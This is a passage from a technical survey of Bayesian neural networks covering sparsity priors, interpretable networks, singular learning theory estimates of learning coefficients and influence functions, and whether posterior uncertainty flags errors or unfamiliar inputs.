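With 100 units, the data fix one combination of the 200 weights completely but barely change the distribution of any single weight, which stays practically N(0, 1). Looking at pairs of weights reveals little more, because it takes about 10,000 independent draws from the posterior to tell a correlation of 0.02 from zero. But the sum of the 100 products is exactly 2 in any single draw, while under the prior it has a standard deviation of 10.

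### The same effect in ReLU networks

A wide ReLU network can also split one unit's contribution among several units. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 can be replaced by two units with weights (1.5, 1) and (2.60, 1.73), which together compute the same function. The squared weights add up to 13 in both versions, so a Gaussian prior gives them the same density. The unit can be split in a continuous range of such ways. Kobialka and colleagues derive how the posterior spreads over these splits in networks with one hidden layer, and show that near these solutions the weights' means and covariances shrink as the layer gets wider. Their analysis covers the posterior only near these solutions.

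For deeper networks, the analysis uses a linear approximation around a trained network. If the network has 10,000 weights and 1,000 training outputs, there are at least 9,000 independent directions in which small weight changes leave every training output the same. The data contain no information about these directions, so the posterior keeps the prior's variance there. Most single weights lie largely along these directions.

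They also found that in a ReLU network without constant terms and with the same prior variance for every weight, training changes the expected sum of squared weights by the same amount in every layer. The average change per weight is therefore a tenth as large in a layer with 2,500 weights as in one with 250.

Kobialka and colleagues collected up to 10 million samples from 10,000 independent chains for networks with four hidden layers. The weights in the middle layers closely matched their Gaussian priors, while many weights in the first and last layers had narrow distributions or several separate peaks. When a small network was used to predict the strength of concrete, 20 chains gave clearly different distributions for the same first-layer weight, but in a larger network that predicted about equally well, the 20 distributions largely overlapped.

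A posterior that looks like the prior could also mean that the network has ignored its data, which can happen with variational inference in wide networks. Kobialka and colleagues therefore examined the correlations between weights in two networks of different sizes. Both networks predicted well, and the larger one still had an intricate pattern of correlations. The pattern is evidence that the network learned something, but nobody can tell from the pattern what it learned.

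### Priors that switch inputs off

Each input has a fixed identity, unlike the hidden units, which have permutation symmetry. For example, in a table of shellfish measurements, the fourth column is always height. A prior can use this fixed identity by grouping all the weights that leave the same input.

Automatic relevance determination, which MacKay and Neal developed in the 1990s, gives each input i its own scale λᵢ. All the weights leaving that input have the prior N(0, σ²λᵢ²), where σ is common to the whole layer. If the input doesn't help with prediction, small values of λᵢ become more probable and its weights shrink together. For a network with 100 inputs, a person can then look at 100 scales instead of thousands of weights.

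Under a spike-and-slab prior, a weight, or every weight on an input, is exactly zero with probability 1 − p (the spike) and otherwise follows a Gaussian (the slab). The posterior then gives an inclusion probability, such as a 97% chance that the network uses height. The horseshoe prior pulls most weights very close to zero, but not exactly to zero, and lets a few grow large, so someone has to choose a threshold below which a weight counts as absent.

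With these priors, an expert can also state a belief about how many inputs matter. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2021), in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, were interested in genetics, where researchers often have a rough idea of this number. An ordinary spike-and-slab prior with p = 0.05 includes each input independently with probability 0.05, so the odds of including another are always 1 to 19, however many are already included. With 400 inputs, it implies about 20 relevant ones, give or take 4.

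Cui and colleagues instead put a distribution directly on the number of relevant inputs and treat every set of that size as equally probable. One of their priors is flat from 0 to 30 and falls steeply after that. With 400 inputs, the prior odds of adding a 30th are about 1 to 12, and the odds of adding a 31st are about 1 to 145. An input that the data barely support is therefore unlikely to be included once 30 others are.

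They also let the expert specify how much of the variation in the outcome the inputs can explain, which may be as little as 1% for a single gene. A program then adjusts the remaining scales until functions drawn from the prior explain roughly that share.

Cui and colleagues added 100 irrelevant inputs and a lot of noise to seven public datasets. The prior with both kinds of knowledge had the lowest error on four of them, though some of the gains were tiny. They also predicted the levels of six substances in the blood of 4,620 people from variants of related genes. Knowledge of how much variation could be explained improved accuracy for every gene, and without it a network with an ordinary Gaussian prior could do worse than always predicting the average. These results mostly measure prediction error, so they don't show whether the networks chose the right variants or would choose the same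 ones again.

### Networks small enough to draw

A list of relevant inputs doesn't show how the network uses them. In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) try to make the whole network small enough to draw. Every weight has a spike-and-slab prior, and every input connects directly to every layer, so a simple relationship can bypass the hidden units. After training, they keep only the weights with an inclusion probability above 0.5, then delete any that aren't on a path from an input to the output.

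On a dataset of breast tumours, a network that started with 5,580 weights typically ended with four or five. All of these connected an input directly to the output, so the result was a linear formula that a doctor could write on a card. It classified 96.5% of the test cases correctly. But its calibration error was 0.155, compared with 0.053 for a network with a horseshoe prior, so its predicted probabilities were much less reliable.

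On the MNIST digits, the network started with 1,314,640 weights. The table gives the median of ten runs for several methods:

| Method | Weights used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear model | 606 | 91.9% |
| Input-skip network | 887 | 96.7% |
| Ordinary network with a sparsity penalty | 12,276 | 98.4% |
| Bayesian network with a horseshoe prior | 29,342 | 98.0% |

The headline figures from Høyheim and colleagues, 97% accuracy and 935 weights, are the highest values across the ten runs. Even 887 weights are too many to follow one by one, so the researchers plotted which pixels the network used for each digit. For a 6, these included pixels in the lower left, where the loop is, and in the upper right, which is usually empty.

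A network that is easier to read can also be less accurate. To tell happy, surprised and neutral faces apart, the input-skip network kept only 24 weights, and its evidence for "happy" came, plausibly, from pixels around the mouth. It was right only 58% of the time. A version with convolutional layers reached 75%, but the method doesn't trace paths through those layers.

Høyheim and colleagues also explain individual predictions. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost any input, so each input variable has a coefficient there, equal to the gradient of the output with respect to that variable. Drawing several sets of weights from the posterior gives an interval for each coefficient. For example, the interval might show that a prediction rises by between 9 and 11 per unit of one variable. The exact linearity requires activation functions like ReLU, but the networks in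 the accuracy tests used a smooth one.

### Do repeated runs select the same inputs?

Høyheim and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the outcome depended only on x₁ and x₂. They mixed x₁ into an irrelevant third input, x₃, and ran each method ten times. With the strongest mixing, which gave x₁ and x₃ a correlation of about 0.99, the input-skip network wrongly included x₃ in all ten runs. One version of the method made the same mistake in every run at a correlation of about 0.7.

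On a harder task with the same near-duplicate inputs, a simpler linear model had the opposite problem. It selected x₁ in five runs and x₃ in the other five, so someone who trained it once would have seen only one of these answers.

If x₁ and x₃ are interchangeable, a posterior could in principle express this ambiguity by assigning 48% probability to using x₁ alone, 48% to x₃ alone and 4% to both. But each input then has an inclusion probability of 52%, so keeping every input above 50% keeps both, the least probable of the three options. Simple variational inference can't represent the ambiguity, because it treats each weight's inclusion as independent of the others. As with the slope β, a list of separate probabilities leaves out information that is in the joint distribution.

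The paths through the network varied more between runs than the inputs it selected. On a nonlinear version of the task without the correlation, the input-skip network found x₁ and x₂ in all ten runs. One variant used between 18 and 109 weights to do so, always with accuracy above 99.5%, so drawings of the network from the ten runs would have shown the same inputs but quite different mechanisms.

The choice of approximation also affects how many connections appear to matter. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampler for spike-and-slab priors. Each weight moves along a continuous path, and when it reaches zero it stays there for a random time. The share of time it spends at zero estimates the probability that it is zero. On a small network for predicting house prices, this sampler set about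 65% of the weights to zero. Variational inference with the same prior set 86% to zero and predicted less accurately. Someone who read the variational result as the posterior would have concluded that far fewer connections mattered than the sampler indicated.

Arnstad and colleagues also applied their sampler to MNIST, where it set between 92% and 98% of the weights to zero. When plotted as images, the first-layer weights looked like random noise under a dense Gaussian prior, but under the sparse prior the nonzero weights formed patterns like pen strokes. Ordinary training produces similar strokes, so the sparse prior mostly removed noise that the Gaussian posterior had added. These were single runs, and the researchers don't expect them to have converged.

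*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* handles correlated inputs differently, by giving each hidden unit a fixed amount of prior variance that its incoming weights must share. If the weight on one input gets most of that variance, little is left for the weights on its near-duplicates. On the abalone dataset, whose size and weight measurements are strongly correlated, a network with one version of this prior could lose about 90% of its weights before its error rose noticeably. With a Gaussian or horseshoe prior, the error began to rise after about 40% to 50% of the weights were removed.

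The paper also compares this network's weights with SHAP values, a form of the Shapley values used with TabPFN. It concludes that the two agree, but its figures support this only in part. The paper lists height among the inputs with large weights, but height ranks sixth of eight by SHAP value. Shell weight ranks third and isn't on that list. Later weights can cancel the effect of a large weight near the input, so the size of the weights is an unreliable guide to influence even in a sparse network.

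### From one heatmap to many

A heatmap is a common way to explain an image classifier's prediction. It colours each pixel by how much it contributed, measured for example by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) draw many sets of weights from an approximate posterior and compute a heatmap for each, which gives a distribution of heatmaps for one image. The gradient depends only on the function the network computes, so rearranging the hidden units doesn't change it. The distribution of heatmaps therefore avoids the symmetries that make the weights hard to interpret.

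Bykov and colleagues prove that for several standard methods, the average of these heatmaps equals the heatmap of the average prediction. This saves computation, but the average can be misleading. Suppose half of the sampled networks recognise trousers by the waistband and the other half by the gap between the legs. The average map would highlight both, although no single network uses both. The researchers therefore also map the features that the sampled networks have in common, and all the features that any substantial share of them uses. A pathologist could start with the regions that nearly all the networks rely on, then check by eye the regions that only some of them use.

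They also group similar heatmaps. For one picture of trousers, the heatmaps from a small convolutional network fell into seven groups, which they interpret as different strategies for making the prediction. The size of each group indicates how much of the approximate posterior follows that strategy.

The distribution can reveal such disagreement where a single heatmap can't, but its usefulness depends on the quality of the approximation. The trousers example used dropout, so some of the seven groups may come from dropout's random deletions rather than real uncertainty about the task. Each map also shows only which pixels influenced the network's output, not what the network computed from them.

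### Do probabilities make a model readable?

In these examples, the parts that people can read are mostly inputs and outputs, which people had named before training. John Wentworth argues in a 2022 forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, that probabilistic models are also readable mostly because of the names people give their variables. He uses a well-known diagram from Judea Pearl's work, in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is easy to follow, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the words, and the same diagram could describe how exercise and room temperature affect sleep. If a computer learned a diagram with thousands of unnamed variables, we couldn't tell from its probabilities what any of them stood for.

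A defender of such models can answer that the structure also helps. If each of the five variables has two values, a complete table of their joint probabilities needs 31 numbers, while the diagram needs only 11. Even without names, a reader can see that the season affects slipperiness only through wetness. In *Building Bayesian Neural Networks with Blocks*, Zhou, Xiong and Singh (2018) similarly use Bayesian neural networks whose output is a sum of separate parts, which makes it easier to find which inputs interact. They expect the additive structure to make the model interpretable and the Bayesian treatment to provide uncertainty estimates.

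This answer is right about structure, but it supports Wentworth's main point. An ordinary network can also have an additive structure, and without one, a distribution over the weights doesn't make a Bayesian neural network any easier to read. Readers also can't tell from the structure what a learned variable means. To judge whether a probability of 0.3 is reasonable, they have to know what it is the probability of.

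Yoshua Bengio and colleagues hope to build a system that estimates probabilities using theories people can understand. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Both parts account for uncertainty, so the system would average over competing theories, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages over settings of its weights.

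Suppose such a system contains two theories about a new drug. One has a probability of 70% and predicts a 1% risk of serious harm, while the other has a probability of 30% and predicts a 50% risk. The weighted average risk is 15.7%. If the theories are explicit, a doctor can see that nearly all of this risk comes from the second theory, read what it assumes, and look for an experiment that would rule it out. With a Bayesian neural network, the doctor could get the same 15.7% and see that the sampled networks disagree, but would have only their weights to examine.

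Wentworth's objection still applies to any concept that the system invents. A theory may contain a variable labelled "toxicity" that tracks something else, such as which hospital reported the data, so people would have to test the label against cases they understand. The plan also relies on large neural networks to generate the theories and approximate the probabilities, so people might read the theories and still not know how the system arrived at them.

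## Can a Bayesian posterior be used to study an ordinary trained network?

After ordinary training, a researcher can build a posterior around the final weights and use samples from it for measurement rather than prediction. The samples show how far the weights can move before the loss rises, and which losses rise and fall together. Researchers have used these measurements to estimate how complex a trained solution is, which data each part of a network responds to, and which training examples affect a given prediction, but the measurements don't reveal what the network computes.

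### Measuring simplicity by volume

The method comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. The theory describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w², so the best weight is zero. The weights with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, a region of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the region has length 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The exponent, 1/2 or 1/4, is the learning coefficient λ. A smaller λ means more of the nearby weights are almost as good as the best one, so specifying a good solution takes fewer bits. When ε is small, halving it adds about λ bits.

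With several weights, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2. In the two-weight network f(x) = uvx, the pairs with uv = 2 form a curve. The loss is constant along this curve and rises quadratically away from it, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

Watanabe's free energy formula connects λ to the posterior. For n training examples and a region of weights around a solution with average loss L,

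−log(evidence for the region) ≈ nL + λ log n

The posterior concentrates on the region where this sum is lowest. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 30. Below about 19,800 examples, the posterior concentrates on A, the simpler solution, and above that it concentrates on B. The theory predicts sudden jumps like this from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate.

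These jumps concern Bayesian learning, whereas ordinary training follows gradients. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to ordinary training is a conjecture.

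### Estimating the coefficient around trained weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, showed how to estimate λ at one particular solution:

1. Train the network in the usual way and call the final weights w\*.
2. Define a posterior that stays near them, proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²). Here L(w) is the average training loss, and the second term is a Gaussian centred on w\*. A larger γ keeps the samples closer.
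3. Set the inverse temperature β to 1/log n. For 50,000 examples β is 0.092, which corresponds to a temperature of about 10.8, so this posterior is warm instead of cold.
4. Draw samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics.
5. Subtract L(w\*) from the average loss of the samples, and multiply the difference by nβ.

The one-weight losses show why this works. If the loss is w² and we leave out the Gaussian, the average sampled loss is 1/(2nβ), and step 5 gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), and step 5 gives 1/4.

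For deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity, mathematicians have derived the true coefficients. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched them closely in networks with up to 100 million weights. When they trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a ResNet-18, so these estimates are meaningful only for comparing similar networks.

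The estimate also depends on γ. If the loss rises by only 0.001w² in some direction and n is 50,000, that direction should contribute 1/2, but it contributes 0.45 with γ = 1 and only 0.04 with γ = 100. A strong Gaussian therefore makes a weakly constrained direction look unused. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable, and its experiments use γ from 1 to 5 and 400 to 2,000 sampling steps. Estimates from studies with different settings are hard to compare.

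### Stages in the training of small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. The model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers split training into stages wherever the estimates levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

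| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again.

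They did the same with a transformer of about 50,000 weights that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Late in training, the estimated coefficient fell for a long time. Meanwhile, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. Someone watching only the ordinary loss would have missed this.

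The theory only partly explains these curves. Strictly, the coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training isn't at one. In the earlier example, the jump from A to B raises λ, but the language model's estimate fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while new structure was forming. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining such falls is an open problem.

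The researchers filled in the table's second column using separate tests, which they designed with earlier studies of induction heads as a guide. They used the curve to decide when in training to look, and they drew the boundaries after seeing the whole curve. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of interpretability research, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

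### One attention head at a time

The procedure also works on part of a network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) took the same kind of language model and sampled the weights of one attention head while holding all other weights fixed. They repeated this for all 16 heads throughout training. The curves of each head's coefficient over training fell into groups that matched the types of head the researchers had identified from behaviour. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with high coefficients had memorised many combinations of tokens.

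They then changed the data used to compute the loss. On general text, the two induction heads ended training with nearly identical coefficients. On computer code, one was clearly higher. To find out why, the researchers disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. When they disabled the head with the higher coefficient, these predictions more often involved punctuation and special characters. The coefficients showed that the heads differed, but the researchers needed a second method to find out how. Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of their estimates, not the values.

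### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a posterior average would change if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards more computer code. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use it to connect parts of a network with kinds of data. Estimating it takes no retraining, because the rate of change equals a covariance under the existing posterior:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

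Here φ is the quantity of interest, ℓ is the loss on the added data, and L is the loss on the original data. To study an attention head, Baker and colleagues let φ be the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights vary. The added data can be a single token in its context.

They then subtract each head's average and interpret the sign of the result. A negative value means that changes to the head which raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head hinders its prediction.

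In a 3-million-weight transformer, they computed these values for every head and 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The first pattern was almost the same for every head and related to where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variation in those layers, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other 11 in all four training runs.

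The second pattern is small but reproducible. The researchers could recognise it as the induction circuit because earlier work had identified those heads. In a larger model where nobody had mapped the circuits, they would have had only a list of heads and a list of tokens to interpret. Baker and colleagues also say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

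An intervention gives stronger evidence. In *Patterning* (2026), reweighting the training data of a small language model along the second pattern made the induction circuit form earlier or later. The reasoning behind the reweighting assumes that ordinary training finds solutions the posterior favours. The result is consistent with that assumption for this model, but doesn't establish it for others.

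### Tracing a prediction to training examples

The quantity φ can also be the loss on one prediction, and the added data can be one training example. The covariance then gives the Bayesian influence function:

influence of example i on prediction j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

Elliott and Murfet (2026) show in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that this and the susceptibility of an attention head are the same quantity with different choices of φ.

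We can check the formula on the one-weight model. After the observation y = 2 at x = 1, the posterior is N(1, 1/2). Suppose we want to predict y = 6 at x = 3, with half the squared error as the loss. The average loss over the posterior is 6.75, and the influence of the observation on it is −5.625. Counting the observation 1.1 times should therefore lower the average loss by about 0.56, to 6.19. Recomputing the posterior gives 6.22 instead, because the formula is exact only for very small changes in the data.

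Classical influence functions answer a similar question using the inverse of the Hessian. If a network has flat directions, its Hessian has no inverse, so people have to alter or approximate it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared their Bayesian method with EK-FAC, a leading approximation of this kind, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They retrained an image classifier with about 2 million weights on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checked how well each method predicted the new losses. The two were about equally accurate, but the Bayesian method took five times as long.

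Results for language models are less clear:

- On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, the Bayesian method predicted the effects of retraining less accurately than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling.
- On Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". These links are plausible, but the researchers didn't retrain the model to confirm them.
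- On the largest Pythia models they timed, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries. Retraining at this size was too expensive, so the comparison covers speed and not accuracy.

Kreer and colleagues also point out that β and γ are part of the definition of the local posterior, so an analyst who changes them is studying a different posterior. Nobody yet has a principled way to choose them.

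### Using the measurements to retrain a large model

According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), the largest models researchers had applied these methods to by November 2026 were Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and a reward model with 9 billion. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones.

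In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked on the 9-billion-weight model, which tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. They wanted it to do better on "hard" comparisons, where the correct answer is the plainer one, and accepted worse results on "easy" ones, where style and correctness agree. They used posterior samples to compute how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses on hard and easy comparisons. They then used these numbers to weight each pair and trained the model again.

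Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on the easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so the overall score hardly changed. The researchers chose the target and the strength of the reweighting by trying several options and checking the results on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may come from that tuning.

People can examine this intervention because each weight belongs to a training pair they can read. As a side effect, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy comparisons for safety-related requests that a chatbot should answer. The researchers suspected training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and found 2,112 of them. Another retraining experiment confirmed that this small group largely explained the drop. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, without any new sampling, which suggests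 that the weights reflect something about the data and not just about one network.

### Does the geometry match the mechanism?

Ji and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B, whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. The task was to predict the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The researchers identified a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 components by disabling and altering parts of the network, without using any measurements from singular learning theory.

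The standard sampler was unsuitable because it moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. A Gaussian strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. The researchers instead made small random changes to one component at a time and kept only those that preserved the predictions.

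The loss was almost exactly quadratic in this region. At one representative setting, the higher-order terms changed the typical estimate by only 0.03%. The estimates therefore measured ordinary curvature, which a Laplace approximation already uses, and almost none of the more complicated geometry that motivates the theory.

At the end of training, components with higher estimated coefficients also tended to be more important, as measured by disabling them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not mapped the circuit. During training, changes in a component's total curvature typically correlated at 0.51 with changes in its importance. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when the researchers replaced the component's own importance with the median for the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a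 trend that all the components shared.

A coefficient can't in general show how much a component matters. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model. Suppose the output is sw plus noise of variance 1, where s is a fixed number and training has set w to 1. The loss is quadratic in w, so the coefficient λ is 1/2 whatever the value of s. Setting w to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10.

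## Does a Bayesian network's uncertainty show when it is wrong?

A Bayesian network's uncertainty tends to be higher on inputs it gets wrong, but it is still low for many errors, and the uncertainty from an ensemble of ordinary networks is often an equally good warning. The uncertainty also depends on the prior and the approximation, so it can be low far from the training data, where most people would expect it to be high.

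Someone who checks a network's predictions without looking inside it wants calibrated confidence, a sound basis for declining to answer, and a warning when an input is unlike the training data. A network can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* that a network that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

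### Calibrated confidence

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a network gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group is 80% accurate, a gap of 10 points, and the second has no gap, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

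Wieczorek and colleagues used IVON, the variational optimiser, to train models that answer questions about photographs, such as whether a pedestrian light is on "walk". For each answer, they averaged the predictions from 64 sampled sets of weights. On the VQAv2 dataset, their largest model, BEiT-3 large, had a calibration error of 0.018, compared with 0.039 after ordinary training. But dropout with 64 runs also had an error of 0.018, and an ensemble of three ordinary networks had an error of 0.020. On a second dataset, NLVR2, dropout had a lower error than IVON (0.017 against 0.029).

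The evidence on simple recalibration is mixed. Wieczorek and colleagues report lower calibration errors than with vector scaling, a relative of temperature scaling, while Samplawski and colleagues found temperature scaling competitive with Bayesian adapters for language models. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that ensembles have matched or beaten Bayesian networks on several measures, but that both often need recalibration. Unlike temperature scaling, its method uses separate factors for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

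Recalibrating an ensemble can also change which class it predicts. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns that this can happen when temperature scaling is applied to each network before their probabilities are averaged. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and two networks give A a probability of 80% while a third gives it 0.1%. The average is 53%, so the ensemble predicts A. If each network is first scaled with a temperature of 3, the average falls to 44% and the ensemble predicts B.

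### Declining to answer

A network can decline whenever its confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer wrong answers but also fewer answers. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore measured how many questions a network can answer if at most a given share of its answers may be wrong. These are the results for BEiT-3 large on VQAv2:

| Method | Networks trained | Runs per question | Answered at 0.5% error | At 1% error | At 5% error |
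|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 21.6% | 32.2% | 63.2% |
| Dropout | 1 | 64 | 25.3% | 34.5% | 63.0% |
| Ensemble | 3 | 3 | 26.5% | 37.0% | 66.3% |
| Variational, mean weights only | 1 | 1 | 25.3% | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| Variational, sampled weights | 1 | 64 | 28.1% | 37.1% | 64.7% |

The sampled variational model does best when wrong answers are penalised heavily, and the ensemble does best at 5% error. Using only the mean weights also beats ordinary training here with no extra computation per question, although on NLVR2 it did worse at 1% error (31% against 41%). All the methods fall far short of a perfect confidence score, which would let the model answer nearly all of the roughly 79% of questions it gets right at 1% error.

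Part of the variational model's lead comes from a new confidence score, which subtracts the standard deviation across the sampled networks from the average probability. An answer with an average of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.15 scores 0.77, while one with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 0.88. With the average alone as the score, the variational model answers 36.0% of the questions at the 1% level, slightly fewer than the ensemble.

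The researchers also set these thresholds using the test answers, which a real user wouldn't have. They therefore ran a second comparison, choosing the threshold on separate data and making the penalty for a wrong answer 100 times the reward for a right one. The variational model scored 23.2, the ensemble 19.8 and ordinary training 17.8, so the variational model's advantage at low error rates doesn't depend on knowing the test answers. When they mixed in harder questions from another dataset, every method lost accuracy equally fast, but the variational model remained better calibrated than the ordinarily trained one.

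### Warnings on unfamiliar inputs

To test whether a network's uncertainty can serve as a warning, researchers give the network a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and check whether its uncertainty is higher for the unfamiliar ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

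In *probly*, published in November 2026, Hofman, Damke and colleagues made a broader comparison than the Llama 3 experiment described earlier. They tested 23 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on CIFAR-10. They scored how well a network chose when to decline by averaging its accuracy as it declined more and more of its most uncertain cases. The unfamiliar images shown to the ImageNet networks were textures and close-up photographs of wildlife.

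| Method | Declining, ImageNet | Declining, CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images, ImageNet | Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.993 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.994 | 0.803 | 0.919 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.982 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.901 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 | 0.780 | 0.894 |
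| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.928 |

The ensemble beats the variational network in every column. The Laplace approximation matches the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images on ImageNet, but does worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. On a harder set of unfamiliar images, which look more like ImageNet's own classes, temperature scaling (0.788) does slightly better than both the Laplace approximation and the ensemble.

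A variant that uses a set of candidate priors instead of one improved on the variational network in all four columns, reaching 0.934 for declining and 0.823 for unfamiliar images on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come simply from combining several networks, as an ensemble does.

These scores are for approximations, so they don't measure how well the exact posterior would do. Researchers have tested that with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and on shifted data the results were worse.

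### Inputs that never varied in training

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, retested the Bayesian ResNet-20 from the earlier Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments. It had beaten an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 test images, but when the same images were heavily pixelated, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. On handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, a small Bayesian network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

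They traced the problem to inputs that never vary in the training data. The corner pixels of an MNIST digit, for example, are always black, with a value of 0. A weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by 0, so it doesn't affect the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior.

Suppose 100 pixels are 0 in every training image and 0.5 in a test image. If their weights into a hidden unit have the prior N(0, 1), each pixel adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the unit's input changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. In ordinary training with weight decay, only the penalty affects these weights, and it moves them to zero, so the 100 pixels have no effect.

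Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't remove the effect of this noise. Suppose a ReLU unit would normally receive an input of −3 and output 0. With the noise, its average output is 0.84, because the noise can raise the output but can't push it below zero. In a linear model, the positive and negative errors would cancel.

The same thing happens with any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training. If two pixels always have equal values, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Convolutional networks have this problem with small patches of the image. Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The noise greatly reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy but barely affected the ordinary network.

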